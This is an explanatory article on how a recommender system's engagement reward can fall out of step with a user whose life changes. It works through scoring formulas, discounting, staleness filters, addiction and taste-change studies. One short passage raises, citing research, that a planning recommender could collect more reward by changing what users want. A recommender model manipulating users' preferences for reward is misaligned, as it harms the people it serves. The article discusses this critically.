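# Keeping a recommender system's reward in step with users whose lives change

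## What a recommender system is rewarded for

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, to show each user. Streaming services, shops and social networks depend on these systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. The system scores each item and shows the items with the highest scores. Its builders decide what the score measures, usually some mix of clicks, likes, purchases and minutes watched. These recorded behaviours are called engagement signals, which the builders take as evidence that an item was worth showing. The number they train the system to maximise is its reward.

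Many people use the same service for years, and in that time they change jobs, fall ill, have children or lose interest in things they used to love. The system can go on recommending items that suited them before. The reward is sometimes the cause, and the people who run or audit the system need to know whether it is before they change anything.

Ana, an invented user, joined a video service soon after her child was born and for several years watched videos about infant sleep, feeding and teething. Her child has now started school, and Ana has taken up gardening. She would like to watch gardening videos, but her home page still shows mostly videos about babies. The cause may be a bad reward, but it could also be that the service's records of Ana are mostly old, or that it has hardly ever shown her a gardening video and so has no evidence that she would watch one.

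### From the catalogue to a ranked list

Large video services typically build a page in four stages, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), which describes YouTube's ranking system. The first stage uses a model to cut the catalogue down to a short list of candidates. In the second, a model that uses more computation per video predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate and how long she would watch if she did. The third stage combines these predictions into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. The last stage adjusts the order, for instance so that the page isn't ten versions of the same thing.

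The system works in stages so that it can respond quickly. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, a review of 228 industry papers, Zou and Sun (2025) point out that a method that improves quality but takes minutes to return a result is useless in practice. The heavy model therefore runs only on the short list. At Pinterest, where people save images to boards, that list holds around 2,000 items per request, according to Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*.

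If the first stage, candidate selection, returns 2,000 videos and none is about gardening, the later stages can't put gardening on Ana's page. Engineers can build a goal into this stage too. Tom's Guide reports in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that X (formerly Twitter) has trained its candidate model to find posts that people read to the end.

The third step, the score, is where the reward is most visible. Its common form is a weighted sum:

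score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a predicted behaviour for this user and this item, and each w is a weight that sets how much that behaviour counts. As a made-up example, suppose Ana's service predicts three behaviours and gives a weight of 1 to each minute watched, 5 to a like and 20 to a share.

| | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
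| Infant-sleep video | 6.0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 6.9 |
| Tomato-pruning video | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 4.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 5.6 |

The infant video goes first. The service expects Ana to like and share the tomato video more often, but the expected minutes outweigh that.

Platforms mostly keep their real weights secret. When Twitter released its code in 2023, it became the first major social network to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and the formula was a weighted sum of this kind. X disclosed more in August 2026. Business Insider read that code as giving about 20 points for copying a post's link to share it, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, according to Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. A like would therefore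 have to be 40 times as likely as a copied link to add the same amount to a post's score.

The purpose of the weights depends on the business. Zou and Sun find that shops mostly want a higher total value of sales, while news, music and video services want people to spend more time and keep coming back, which lets the services sell memberships or advertisements. Zhou and colleagues report that Pinterest has set its weights through ad hoc analysis and repeated live experiments, often for weeks or months, after which decision makers choose among results that improve one metric and worsen another.

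### Counting what happens later

A score like the one above ranks each video by what Ana will do with it right now. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) explains why this can mislead, using the example of Spotify, the audio streaming service. A listener discovers a podcast through one recommendation and is still listening sixty days later. Almost all the value of that recommendation came after the first click, and a system that predicts first clicks gives it no credit for the rest. Maystre, Russo and Zhao also concede that the short-sighted approach might be nearly optimal, since people may be best served by whatever they are most likely to play in the moment, a question that has to be settled by experiment.

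Reinforcement learning is the usual way to formulate the longer-term problem. It is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes an action, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more over time. Translated to recommendation, its terms are these:

- The **state** is the information that the system has when it makes a choice. In a design from Pinterest, which Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *RecoMind*, it consists of an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a user's interests) together with the last few items shown and the user's reaction to each. When a new reaction comes in, the oldest drops out.
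- The **action** is what the system shows: one item, or an ordering of the whole short list.
- The **reward** is the number that follows the action. In *RecoMind* it is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so the same formula as before.
- The **policy** is the rule that leads from state to action.
- The **horizon** is how many steps ahead count at all.
- The **discount factor**, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

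The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and T the horizon.

Changing γ can change which of Ana's two videos wins, even when Ana and the weights stay the same. Suppose the infant video brings its 6.9 points and adds nothing later, while the tomato video brings 5.6 points and starts her on a series that adds one point at each of the next ten steps. With γ = 0, only the present counts, so the infant video wins. With γ = 0.4, the ten later points are worth about 0.7 in total, so the tomato video reaches 6.3 and still loses. With γ = 0.9, they are worth about 5.9, and the tomato video wins with 11.5.

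*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, uses a toy model to show how the difference might be large in practice. The system can recommend "Chocolate", which is immediately appealing, or "Kale", which is less appealing but leaves people more satisfied with the service. Engagement equals the user's satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by 8 for Chocolate or by 2 for Kale, so at any given moment Chocolate produces four times as much engagement. But each Chocolate recommendation lowers satisfaction a little, and each Kale recommendation raises it. With the parameters plotted in the paper, a user who gets only Chocolate ends up with a satisfaction of about 0.08 and an engagement of 0.6 per step, while a user who gets only Kale settles at about 0.92 and 1.8. The best policy in the model recommends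 Kale when satisfaction is low and Chocolate once it is high enough.

These figures come from a made-up user, but Maystre and colleagues report an A/B test on real ones, an experiment that assigns users at random to one of two versions. It tested recommendations of podcasts that the listener had never tried. The first version maximised the chance of a first play, and the second also took account of listening in the weeks after. Their recommendations differed for 63% of users, and among those users the second version brought 81% more listening minutes from the recommendation. The test covered one product at one company, but it is evidence that rewarding only the next click is not good enough.

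Platforms took a long time to start rewarding long-term outcomes because delayed effects are hard to measure. One recommendation is a tiny part of sixty days of someone's life. If Ana is still watching gardening videos in two months, it is unclear whether the cause is the first video, the reminders that followed or an earlier playlist. Mladenov and colleagues add that a policy's effects on satisfaction can unfold over tens of thousands of interactions, while the effect of any single choice is too small to distinguish from the noise in user behaviour.

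"Long-term" also covers very different lengths of time. Maystre and colleagues note that two earlier systems used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. At 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its value. In *RecoMind*, the sum of rewards ends when the user leaves the app. Even sixty days is short for Ana, whose interests changed over years. A system that plans over weeks may account for that change no better than one that predicts clicks.

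### How much of this is reinforcement learning

Recommender systems use reinforcement learning less than the research literature might suggest. Ben Ayed and colleagues call its deployment in web-scale recommenders scarce, and attribute this to the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and to the cost and risk of rebuilding a working system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems use it for only a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing system around it, and that many papers with "real-world" in their description report only simulations or tests on past data.

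The YouTube system fits that pattern. It uses reinforcement learning for the third stage, combining predictions into a score, while other models still supply the candidates and most of the inputs. Pinterest's 2026 system uses reinforcement learning more narrowly. For each request, its agent sets two of the weights in the sum, choosing each from seven possible values, but it never picks the items themselves. It uses γ = 0, so it doesn't plan ahead.

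It hardly matters to Ana whether a conventional model sorts by a fixed weighted sum or an agent maximises the same sum over sixty days. Both raise the value of a formula that somebody wrote at some point. If the formula fits her badly, both will serve her badly, and the agent may serve her worse. "Reward" therefore covers both from here on.

### What can stay fixed while the user changes

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers or users want, so that maximising the reward gives bad results. A fixed reward isn't necessarily misspecified. If minutes watched were a perfect measure of what Ana values, the formula could stay the same for twenty years. As her interests moved from babies to tomatoes, the minutes she spent on each would change, and so would the predictions and her home page. Problems start when part of this process doesn't change as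 she does. That part could be the data behind the predictions, the weights, or the definition of the reward.

The data may be at fault. The service's user estimate, its current model of Ana's interests, comes from her past behaviour, most of which dates from when she had a baby in the house. Suppose she would actually now watch the infant video for a minute and a half, with a 2% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of sharing it, and the tomato video for five minutes. With those figures, the infant video's score drops to 1.8 and the tomato video's rises to 6.6, without any change to the weights. Under the definition above, this isn't reward misspecification, because the reward measures the right thing and the service has predicted it wrongly.

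Frequent retraining does not always prevent this. YouTube's ranking function trains continuously on the past few days of activity, but it also uses predictions from other models, so a newly trained model can still rely on an old summary of a person. Data and reward are not always separate, either. *RecoMind* uses the existing model's predictions as the reward. The Pinterest team considers this an advantage because it keeps the new policy close to behaviour that has already proved safe, but if the existing model is wrong about Ana, the new agent is rewarded for making the same mistake.

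The weights can be out of date even if the predictions in the table are accurate. Ana may indeed let infant videos run for six minutes, perhaps out of nostalgia or because they start automatically while she is cooking. When she had a newborn, six minutes of her attention was good evidence that a video helped. It is weaker evidence now, and her likes are better evidence. Raising the weight on a like from 5 to 20 gives the infant video a score of 8.4 and the tomato video 8.6, which reverses their order without any new data about her.

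In many companies nobody makes that change. Zhou and colleagues write that engineers refresh the ranking model often but treat the weights as "long-lived constants", and that one set of weights for everybody can get the trade-offs wrong for particular users and situations. X appears to change its weights more often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of X's published code, Mick reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" took five values within a few months, going from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72, and that the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Weights that change this often can still be wrong for Ana, because X changes them for everyone at once.

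Finally, the definition of the reward may leave out what the user wants. Perhaps Ana wants to spend two minutes on a gardening video finding out why her tomato leaves have gone yellow, then go outside and do something about it. Minutes, likes and shares don't record whether that happened. A lower weight on minutes would help her a little, but it would also push down the long videos she enjoys on winter evenings. The service would have to measure something else, for instance by asking her a week later whether the video was useful. Mathematically, adding a signal is the same as changing its weight from zero, but it takes more work. An engineer can change an existing weight in an afternoon, whereas someone first has to notice that a signal is missing, and a signal that has never been collected has no history to learn from.

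## Finding which part of the system is out of date

At least four different faults could fill Ana's home page with baby videos, and each needs a different repair.

| What is out of date | What it would look like for Ana | Would perfect prediction of her behaviour cure it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | A review of a pushchair that shops stopped selling last year | Usually, because people skip old news | Remove the item |
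| The user estimate | A prediction of six minutes for a teething video that she would now close after one | Yes | Collect newer evidence about her |
| The weights | She does watch for six minutes, but minutes no longer indicate what they did when she had a newborn | No | Change the weights |
| What the reward measures | No recorded behaviour distinguishes the video that saved her tomatoes from one that wasted her evening | No | Measure something new |

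### The perfect-prediction test

The third column is the main test. Suppose the service could predict exactly what Ana would do today with every video in the catalogue, including the gardening videos it has never shown her, and ranked the videos by its current reward. If gardening moves to the top, the reward was fine and the service had predicted her behaviour wrongly. If infant care stays at the top, the reward is at fault, and newer data about her behaviour won't help.

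Ana passed this test in the earlier example, where she would actually watch the infant video for only a minute and a half, and correct predictions put the tomato video first under the old weights. Now suppose she watches infant-care videos for 6 minutes on average and gardening videos for 4. When asked afterwards, she calls 1 in 5 of the infant-care videos worthwhile and 4 in 5 of the gardening videos. The reward counts only minutes watched.

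With perfect predictions, the service compares 6 minutes of viewing with 4 and picks infant care every time. Ten infant care videos produce 60 minutes of viewing, but Ana is glad to have seen only two of them. Ten gardening videos would have produced 40 minutes of viewing and eight worthwhile videos. Better prediction makes things worse for her, because a model that mistakenly put gardening first a quarter of the time would give her an average of 3.5 worthwhile videos in ten instead of two.

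*The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Ludwig and Raghavan, makes the general point with an imagined "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. The pantry records that every bag gets eaten and orders bigger ones. Its predictions about eating are correct, but the owner is worse off. More data would improve the predictions without revealing what the owner wants, because eating is only indirect evidence of that. The paper adds that this problem doesn't arise if the goal really is to maximise engagement. Whoever runs the test therefore has to decide first what the service is for.

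No service has perfect predictions, so an auditor has to approximate them. The auditor can take the videos Ana saw last month, replace the predicted minutes, likes and shares in the formula with her actual ones, and see which topic scores higher. If her log contains hardly any gardening videos, the service has to show her some first.

Another approximation is to check the ranking model's calibration on content that is unfamiliar to users, meaning how closely its predictions match what people go on to do. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), by a team at the Chinese shopping app Taobao, recommends this check. The team had first tried showing people more unfamiliar items, but a controlled test found no significant gain and a downward trend in engagement. The ranking model had been overestimating how much people would like these items, so the team worked on choosing them better instead of adding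 more. The direction of the error matters for Ana too. If the model predicts too little interest in gardening, her user estimate is probably out of date, but if it predicts too much, extra gardening videos may only annoy her.

Outdated estimates of users' preferences are a likely problem in any long-running service. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many recommendation algorithms assume preferences never change, and even in algorithms that allow for change, years of old clicks can outweigh a new interest.

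### Items that have gone stale

An auditor should check the items separately, because the perfect-prediction test can miss one that is out of date. If Ana doesn't know that the safety advice in a video has changed, she may watch all of it and like it. Checking the items also requires no data about Ana.

The best-documented repair comes from Google Discover, a personalised feed of web articles in Google's search app. In *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an article goes out of date. Supersession happens when a newer article makes it obsolete. For example, a report that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani is weighing offers is obsolete once there is news that he has signed with the Dodgers. Relevance decay happens when an article goes out of date without a newer one replacing it, as a guide to tonight's meteor shower does by tomorrow.

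Google built a filter for each. The supersession filter is a language model that takes two articles on the same topic and classifies whether the newer one makes the older one stale. The team trained it on about 1.1 million pairs labeled by a larger model. On 550 pairs rated by people, the filter caught 95% of the stale cases, and 83.5% of the cases it flagged were stale.

The decay filter uses an article's text, images and video to predict what share of its first thirty days of visits will have happened by a given age, from twelve hours to two weeks. Once the predicted share reaches 90%, the filter removes the article. Either filter can remove an article before the ranking model scores it. The older method waited for engagement to fall, so the system had to show a stale article to many people before it could detect that the article was stale.

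User reports of stale articles fell by 54.9% over two years, with reports of superseded articles down 64.0% and reports of decayed ones down 34.4%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and Google also upgraded the models and extended them to more regions during that time, so the filters may not explain the whole decline. However, a controlled experiment also suggests that the filters work. Human raters judged articles that gained or lost views when Google switched the filters on. About 11.2% of those that lost views were stale, compared with 4.3% of those that gained them. A conventional combination of age limits and engagement cut-offs made no measurable difference in the same kind of test.

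Neither filter uses any information about the person reading. That works for articles about a meteor shower, which is over for everybody, but a good guide to infant sleep stays useful for as long as people have babies. The filters should therefore keep the guide in the pool, and it would remain on Ana's page. Bai and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the remaining complaints concerned articles the user had already seen, which a filter that treats all readers alike can't detect. Discover's filters remove stale items but don't change the user estimate, the weights or the definition of the reward.

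### Whether engagement keeps itself up to date

One might object that a reward such as "maximise engagement" can't go out of date because it doesn't specify topics such as babies or tomatoes. When Ana's interests change, so does what she engages with, and a system that maximises engagement will adjust its recommendations.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θₜ for everything about a person at time t that affects how she judges what she sees, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. A recommender trained on clicks maximises the sum, over all t, of the reward the person with θₜ would give. Each click comes from Ana as she is when she clicks, so the reward is always current.

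The objection is right about topics, but it assumes a minute of her attention is worth the same to her no matter what she watches or when. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows formally why this assumption can be false, even for a company that only wants to make its users happy.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. The other thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the person really wants. A session then has two parts. In the first, Ana still gets something out of the videos. After each one, she wants another with probability q, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. In the second, she would rather stop, but each video has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, and she keeps watching as long as that keeps happening.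 This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Let v be the average value to her of a video in the first part, and W the value of whatever else she could have done in the time it takes to watch one. Then:

expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to Ana = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p increases the number of videos watched and reduces the benefit. The service can record the first quantity but not the second.

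The model treats users as static, so it doesn't describe how Ana's life changes. It can still describe her at two different times. With made-up figures, v = 3 and W = 1 throughout:

| | q | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos she gets hooked on | Total watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant care, with a newborn | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Infant care, now | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
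| Gardening, now | 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Ana watches six infant-care videos per session in both periods, but her benefit has dropped by three quarters. The service can't detect this drop from the number of videos she watches. Its engagement data are fully up to date, yet identical to the data from years ago.

If the service keeps choosing increasingly moreish infant videos, her sessions lengthen from six videos towards nine, and the company's figures improve steadily while she benefits less. At nine, where p = 6/7, her benefit is zero, and beyond that point she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

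They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second doesn't involve any lapse of self-control. Ana may sensibly watch a whole ten-part series on yellow tomato leaves because the answer is in part ten, even though a two-minute video would have told her.

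In the model, the objection succeeds if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, because maximising engagement then gives the user nearly the best result available. A service that carried only gardening tutorials of similar quality might come close to meeting these conditions, but a general video service probably doesn't.

Evidence from real feeds is mixed on whether engagement reflects what users want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own liking, and the results resembled a feed ranked for maximum engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants also said that they preferred high-quality sources, though their engagement showed no such preference. But *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports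 that satisfaction and watch time rose together when a short-video platform trained its model partly on questionnaire answers. That test lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people came to regret the extra viewing, but it is a reason not to assume that all extra watch time is bad for users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) finds in theory and simulation that optimising engagement signals can leave users much worse off, but also that a sufficiently patient platform could achieve close to the best possible results for both engagement and user benefit.

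### Habit, anxiety and a change of life stage

Habit is the clearest case in which current engagement misleads. Ana may open the app at nine every evening and let it play because she did so for years while feeding a baby. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. Their baseline recommender maximised engagement and gave recent reactions more weight to keep up with shifting preferences. Most of the simulated users for whom most content was addictive still ended up using it compulsively. The simulated environment was very simple, but the result addresses the objection directly because the harm occurred even though the recommender kept adapting.

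*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classed 27% of the TikTok users in its survey as highly likely to be addicted. The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and may not be typical, and a questionnaire can't establish a clinical addiction. Even a much lower share would be a lot of people for a large service to misread.

Ana could try to correct the system by watching less of what she doesn't value, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how much less. Suppose again that she watches 6 minutes of each infant-care video she opens and 4 minutes of each gardening video, and that she always opens the gardening ones. The system stops favoring infant care only when she opens fewer than two thirds of the infant-care videos offered, since 6 × 2/3 = 4 minutes per video offered. She would have to keep turning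 down more than one in three, including some she would have found worthwhile, which is a lot to ask of someone who watches out of habit.

Anxiety produces engagement too. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that algorithms trained on behaviour favour fast emotional reactions, such as fear, anger and envy, because these are frequent and easy to predict. A video about signs that a child is falling behind at school might frighten Ana into watching it to the end, and then three more like it. Her watch time would be high, current and accurately predicted. Lerman's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health.

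Finally, the same behaviour can mean something different after a life event. *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (2021) describes how women often keep using pregnancy websites and apps after a miscarriage, while the advertisements progress as if the pregnancy had continued, from yoga classes to nursery furniture. Before the loss, a visit to a pregnancy site was decent evidence that a woman wanted to see such things. Afterwards, she may be there to find out what happened to her. The paper argues that companies could easily detect the loss from searches or posts, so part of the fault lies in the user estimate. But the reward is also at fault, because even if a company predicted her clicks perfectly, a system rewarded for clicks would keep showing her cots as long as she sometimes clicked on them.

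Carroll and colleagues give another reason to distrust a reward that is always current. A system that plans ahead can also collect more reward by changing what the user wants, which gives it an influence incentive.

### Telling wrong weights from a missing measurement

If the reward fails the perfect-prediction test, the service next needs to find out whether new weights would fix it. This takes evidence of value that doesn't come from the reward itself. A small survey is enough, such as one asking a sample of viewers whether a video was worthwhile, because diagnosing a fault takes far fewer answers than building the answers into the reward.

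The auditor then looks for weights on the existing signals that put videos in the same order as the answers. In the earlier scoring table, raising the weight on a like from 5 to 20 put the tomato video first. If the new weights also give the right order for other videos and other people in Ana's position, changing the weights is enough.

Ana watches two tomato videos for four minutes each and neither likes nor shares them. Only one explains why her plants' leaves are yellow. A weighted sum gives both videos the same score whatever the weights are, so the service has to measure something new to tell them apart. When an auditor finds many pairs like this, with matching behaviour but consistently different answers, there is no point in tuning the weights further.

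Old survey answers, if the company has kept them, can show when the fault began. If the present weights matched what parents of newborns said three years ago but don't match what the same people say now, the weights have gone out of date for them. If they never matched, the reward was wrong from the start. The auditor should make this comparison separately for people at different stages of life, because minutes watched might correlate with value among viewers as a whole but not among parents whose children have started school.

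In surveys, people may say they want serious news because it sounds better than the truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that a company can learn about large groups from a small survey, but only while the relation between people's characteristics and their preferences stays stable. A life event can change that relation for one person overnight, so a company can't run the survey once and rely on it for years.

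There are also ways to look for the fault in behaviour:

- Switch autoplay off for a random group of users. If viewing of infant-care videos collapses and viewing of gardening videos barely changes, much of the infant-care viewing was probably not a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest the reverse comparison, looking at which topics gain most when a platform introduces autoplay.
- Insert a suggested break. People who were still enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, while people who were only hooked have a chance to leave.
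- Compare the length of sessions with the number of people who come back. Longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign.
- Compare quick signals, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as finishing an article or commenting on it. A topic that does far better on the quick signals needs a closer look.

An audit of Facebook that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe shows why it is useful to compare automatic choices with deliberate ones. Facebook's main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or of a different religion in India, although users had told the researchers that they valued these posts about as much as other friends' posts. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. Giving deliberate signals more weight would therefore have reduced the distortion, but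 it might not have removed it, since deliberate choices can also be biased.

A more direct measure is the share of viewing time that goes to things people have said they don't want. In the *Compass* (2026) field study, users listed what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid, and a classifier labelled the videos in their feeds accordingly. The researchers could then calculate each kind's share of a person's watch time. The result depends on how strict the classifier is. Both systems in the study filtered out the unwanted videos, yet the measured share wasn't zero, because the researchers used a looser threshold for measuring than for filtering. An auditor comparing this year with last year has to use the same threshold for both.

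Several faults can be present at once, so the order of repair matters. If Ana's user estimate is old and the weights are also wrong, the company should correct the estimate first and then repeat the test. Otherwise an engineer may raise the weight on likes to compensate for a bad prediction about her, which would also change the page of every user for whom the predictions were right.

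## Measuring how people change and how fast the system follows

Correcting Ana's user estimate once won't be enough, because her interests will change again. The people who run the service need to know its adaptation lag, which is how long its recommendations take to follow a change in a user and can be counted in items or days. They also need to know how quickly people change, since that determines how much lag is tolerable. A two-month lag would hardly matter to Ana if her tastes drifted over twenty years, but it would matter a lot if her life changed last week.

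### Changes over decades

Few datasets run long enough to show people getting older. For *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (2025), Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues used the only one they know of that does and also records users' ages. It comes from Last.fm, which logs what people play on Spotify, YouTube and other platforms. The full dataset holds about two billion plays by more than 120,000 users between February 2005 and March 2020, according to *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025), which uses the same data. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* covers over 40,000 of these users and about 542 million plays of more than a million songs, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*.

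Users can enter their age when they register, so the researchers could match listening to age. *The Soundtrack of Aging in a Zero-Click Culture* (Dinerstein, 2025) explains that they calculated yearly figures for each listener, including total plays and the number of different songs and artists. They also worked out how old each listener was when a song came out, to see whether people favour the music of their youth.

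Younger users mostly play a broad range of current popular music, while older users have more personal habits. The range of artists and genres widens between adolescence and adulthood and later narrows. From middle age, people keep returning to songs from their youth, though they play new ones too. According to *Soundtracks of our lives*, a summary of the study in The Brighter Side of News, plays peak at about 2,300 a year at age 19 and fall below 600 by age 58; the number of different songs peaks at more than 800 a year at about 22, roughly twice the figure for people in their fifties.

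These averages don't show that growing older causes the change. The listeners' ages run from 10 to 64, but the data cover only fifteen years, so no listener appears at both 19 and 58, and the curve compares different people. Those who were 58 in 2013 grew up with records and radio, and may have played fewer songs online at any age. People of 58 who sign up to Last.fm and keep using it are also an unusual group. The Brighter Side of News also reports that the ages are not always reliable, that the data include little older music, and that the sample is weighted towards 2013 and 2014. This weighting makes age and year of birth almost interchangeable, so their effects are hard to separate.

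Averages by age can't separate the effects of ageing, year of birth and people leaving the service, but the listening records allow other comparisons. A researcher could follow the same listeners from 25 to 35, then compare people who were 25 in 2006 with people who were 25 in 2018. If both groups change similarly as they get older, ageing is a better explanation than year of birth. The researcher would also have to check whether people who left the service had already listened differently from those who stayed.

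In a Spotify study, *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues (2022) followed 100,000 paying listeners in the United States for four years. They found that older listeners discovered more music, which seems to contradict the idea that people explore less as they age. The number of different songs played was 16% of the total number of plays among listeners aged 18 to 24, and 26% among those aged 55 to 64.

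Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count. Young people on Last.fm play more different songs in a year, but they also play far more music. Based on the figures above, they play roughly one different song for every three plays, compared with roughly one for every two among people in their fifties. So older listeners repeat songs less in the Last.fm data too.

"Diversity" has the same problem. The Last.fm study measures how evenly people divide their plays among artists and songs, and according to the news summary, this score rises from about 0.31 at age 15 to nearly 0.60 at 40. Mok and colleagues measure how musically similar a person's songs are to one another, and by that measure younger people's listening is more diverse. An auditor checking whether a user's interests have narrowed has to choose one of these measures before looking at the data.

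Mok and colleagues also compared their main sample, which included only people who stayed active and subscribed every month, with a sample of paying users chosen without that condition. In the second sample, distinct songs made up 17% of plays for the youngest group and 30% for the oldest, a gap of 13 percentage points compared with 10 in the main sample. Selecting loyal users therefore made the gap between young and old look smaller but didn't create it.

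Bruce Ferwerda, who co-wrote the Last.fm study, warns in ICOHN's *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025) that recommenders could leave older listeners stuck in "nostalgic loops". He suggests balancing nostalgia with carefully chosen new music. That seems a sensible starting point for a new user when the service knows only her age. It would be a poor rule for Ana, because an average for people in their forties doesn't reveal that she has taken up gardening. Tastes also change slowly with age, so even a recommender that takes several months to adapt can keep up with a shift that takes ten years.

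### Changes after a move, and within half an hour

Moving home is a more sudden change, and researchers can date it. In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity*, Way, Gil and colleagues (2019) used data on 16.4 million Spotify listeners to ask whether people's tastes change when they move to another US state. They paired each person whose main listening location changed between spring and autumn 2017 with someone of the same gender and age group who stayed in the original state. This produced 592,716 pairs, from which they sampled 1,000 per state.

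The researchers described each person's taste by sorting the 10,000 most-played artists into 200 genres and counting how often the person played each genre. Compared with people who stayed, movers showed no significant shift away from their old state's tastes or towards their new state's. Most individual changes were within normal month-to-month variation.

To study longer-term effects, the researchers looked at people who spent at least two of three Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays in a different state, and assumed that they had once lived there. Of these people, 64% had tastes closer to those of the old state than the new one. But compared with similar people who had stayed, 57.5% had tastes that leaned towards the new state. Moving therefore seems to change people's tastes, but only slightly.

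Part of that stability may come from how it was measured. Someone can move from Ohio to Texas without changing their job, friends or family life, and counting only the most popular artists could hide a new interest in a local band. The listening records also include songs that Spotify recommended, so if Spotify kept recommending the old music, people's tastes would look more stable than they were. Way and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that streaming lets people take their music with them and choose what to play wherever they live.

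Their method is useful for detecting change in other settings. It subtracts the change in similar people from the change in the person of interest, and compares the result with normal monthly variation:

size of change = (her change − change in similar users) / normal monthly variation

Suppose gardening rises from 5% of Ana's searches in March to 45% in April, a change of 40 percentage points. Among similar users, the share rises by 10 points because it's spring. If a typical user's share varies by about 10 points (one standard deviation) from month to month, Ana's change beyond the seasonal rise is (40 − 10)/10 = 3 times the normal variation. That's large enough to take seriously, although the service should check again in May before it treats the change as lasting. Without the comparison to similar users, the service might mistake the seasonal rise for a lasting change in many users' interests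 every April.

The example uses searches because Ana can type "tomato blight" even if her home page has never shown her a video about tomatoes, whereas the videos she watches depend partly on what the service offers. Mok and colleagues similarly separate listening driven by Spotify's recommendations and playlists from listening that users start themselves. They also find that listeners discover new music in phases and follow a yearly cycle around the December holidays, so a burst of new interests in December is weak evidence of a lasting change.

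People's reactions can change much faster than this. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked paid online participants to read 50 comics from five series, such as a family strip and an office strip, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, and another 38 people saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. Both groups saw the same comics, and most participants finished in less than half an hour.

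If people's preferences were fixed, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups, but three of the five did not. The largest gap was 0.57 points, for a liberal political cartoonist whose work people rated higher when it came in rotation. The size of that gap is less certain than the published range of 0.30 to 0.84 suggests, because the researchers calculated the range by resampling individual ratings, which ignores that some people rate everything highly.

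The order also affected what people thought of the recommendations afterwards. Of those who saw the series in rotation, 77.5% said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 63% of those who saw one series at a time. A company that surveys user satisfaction could get different answers just by rearranging the same items.

The comics test shows that the order of recommendations can change how much people enjoy them, perhaps because people get bored. That is different from preference change, which is a lasting change in what someone wants. Ana may be tired of tomato videos after watching ten in a row and want more the next day. If the service dropped gardening from her user estimate after every such dip in interest, it would have almost no lag but would often be wrong about her. An auditor should check that a fast system is following lasting changes and not moods.

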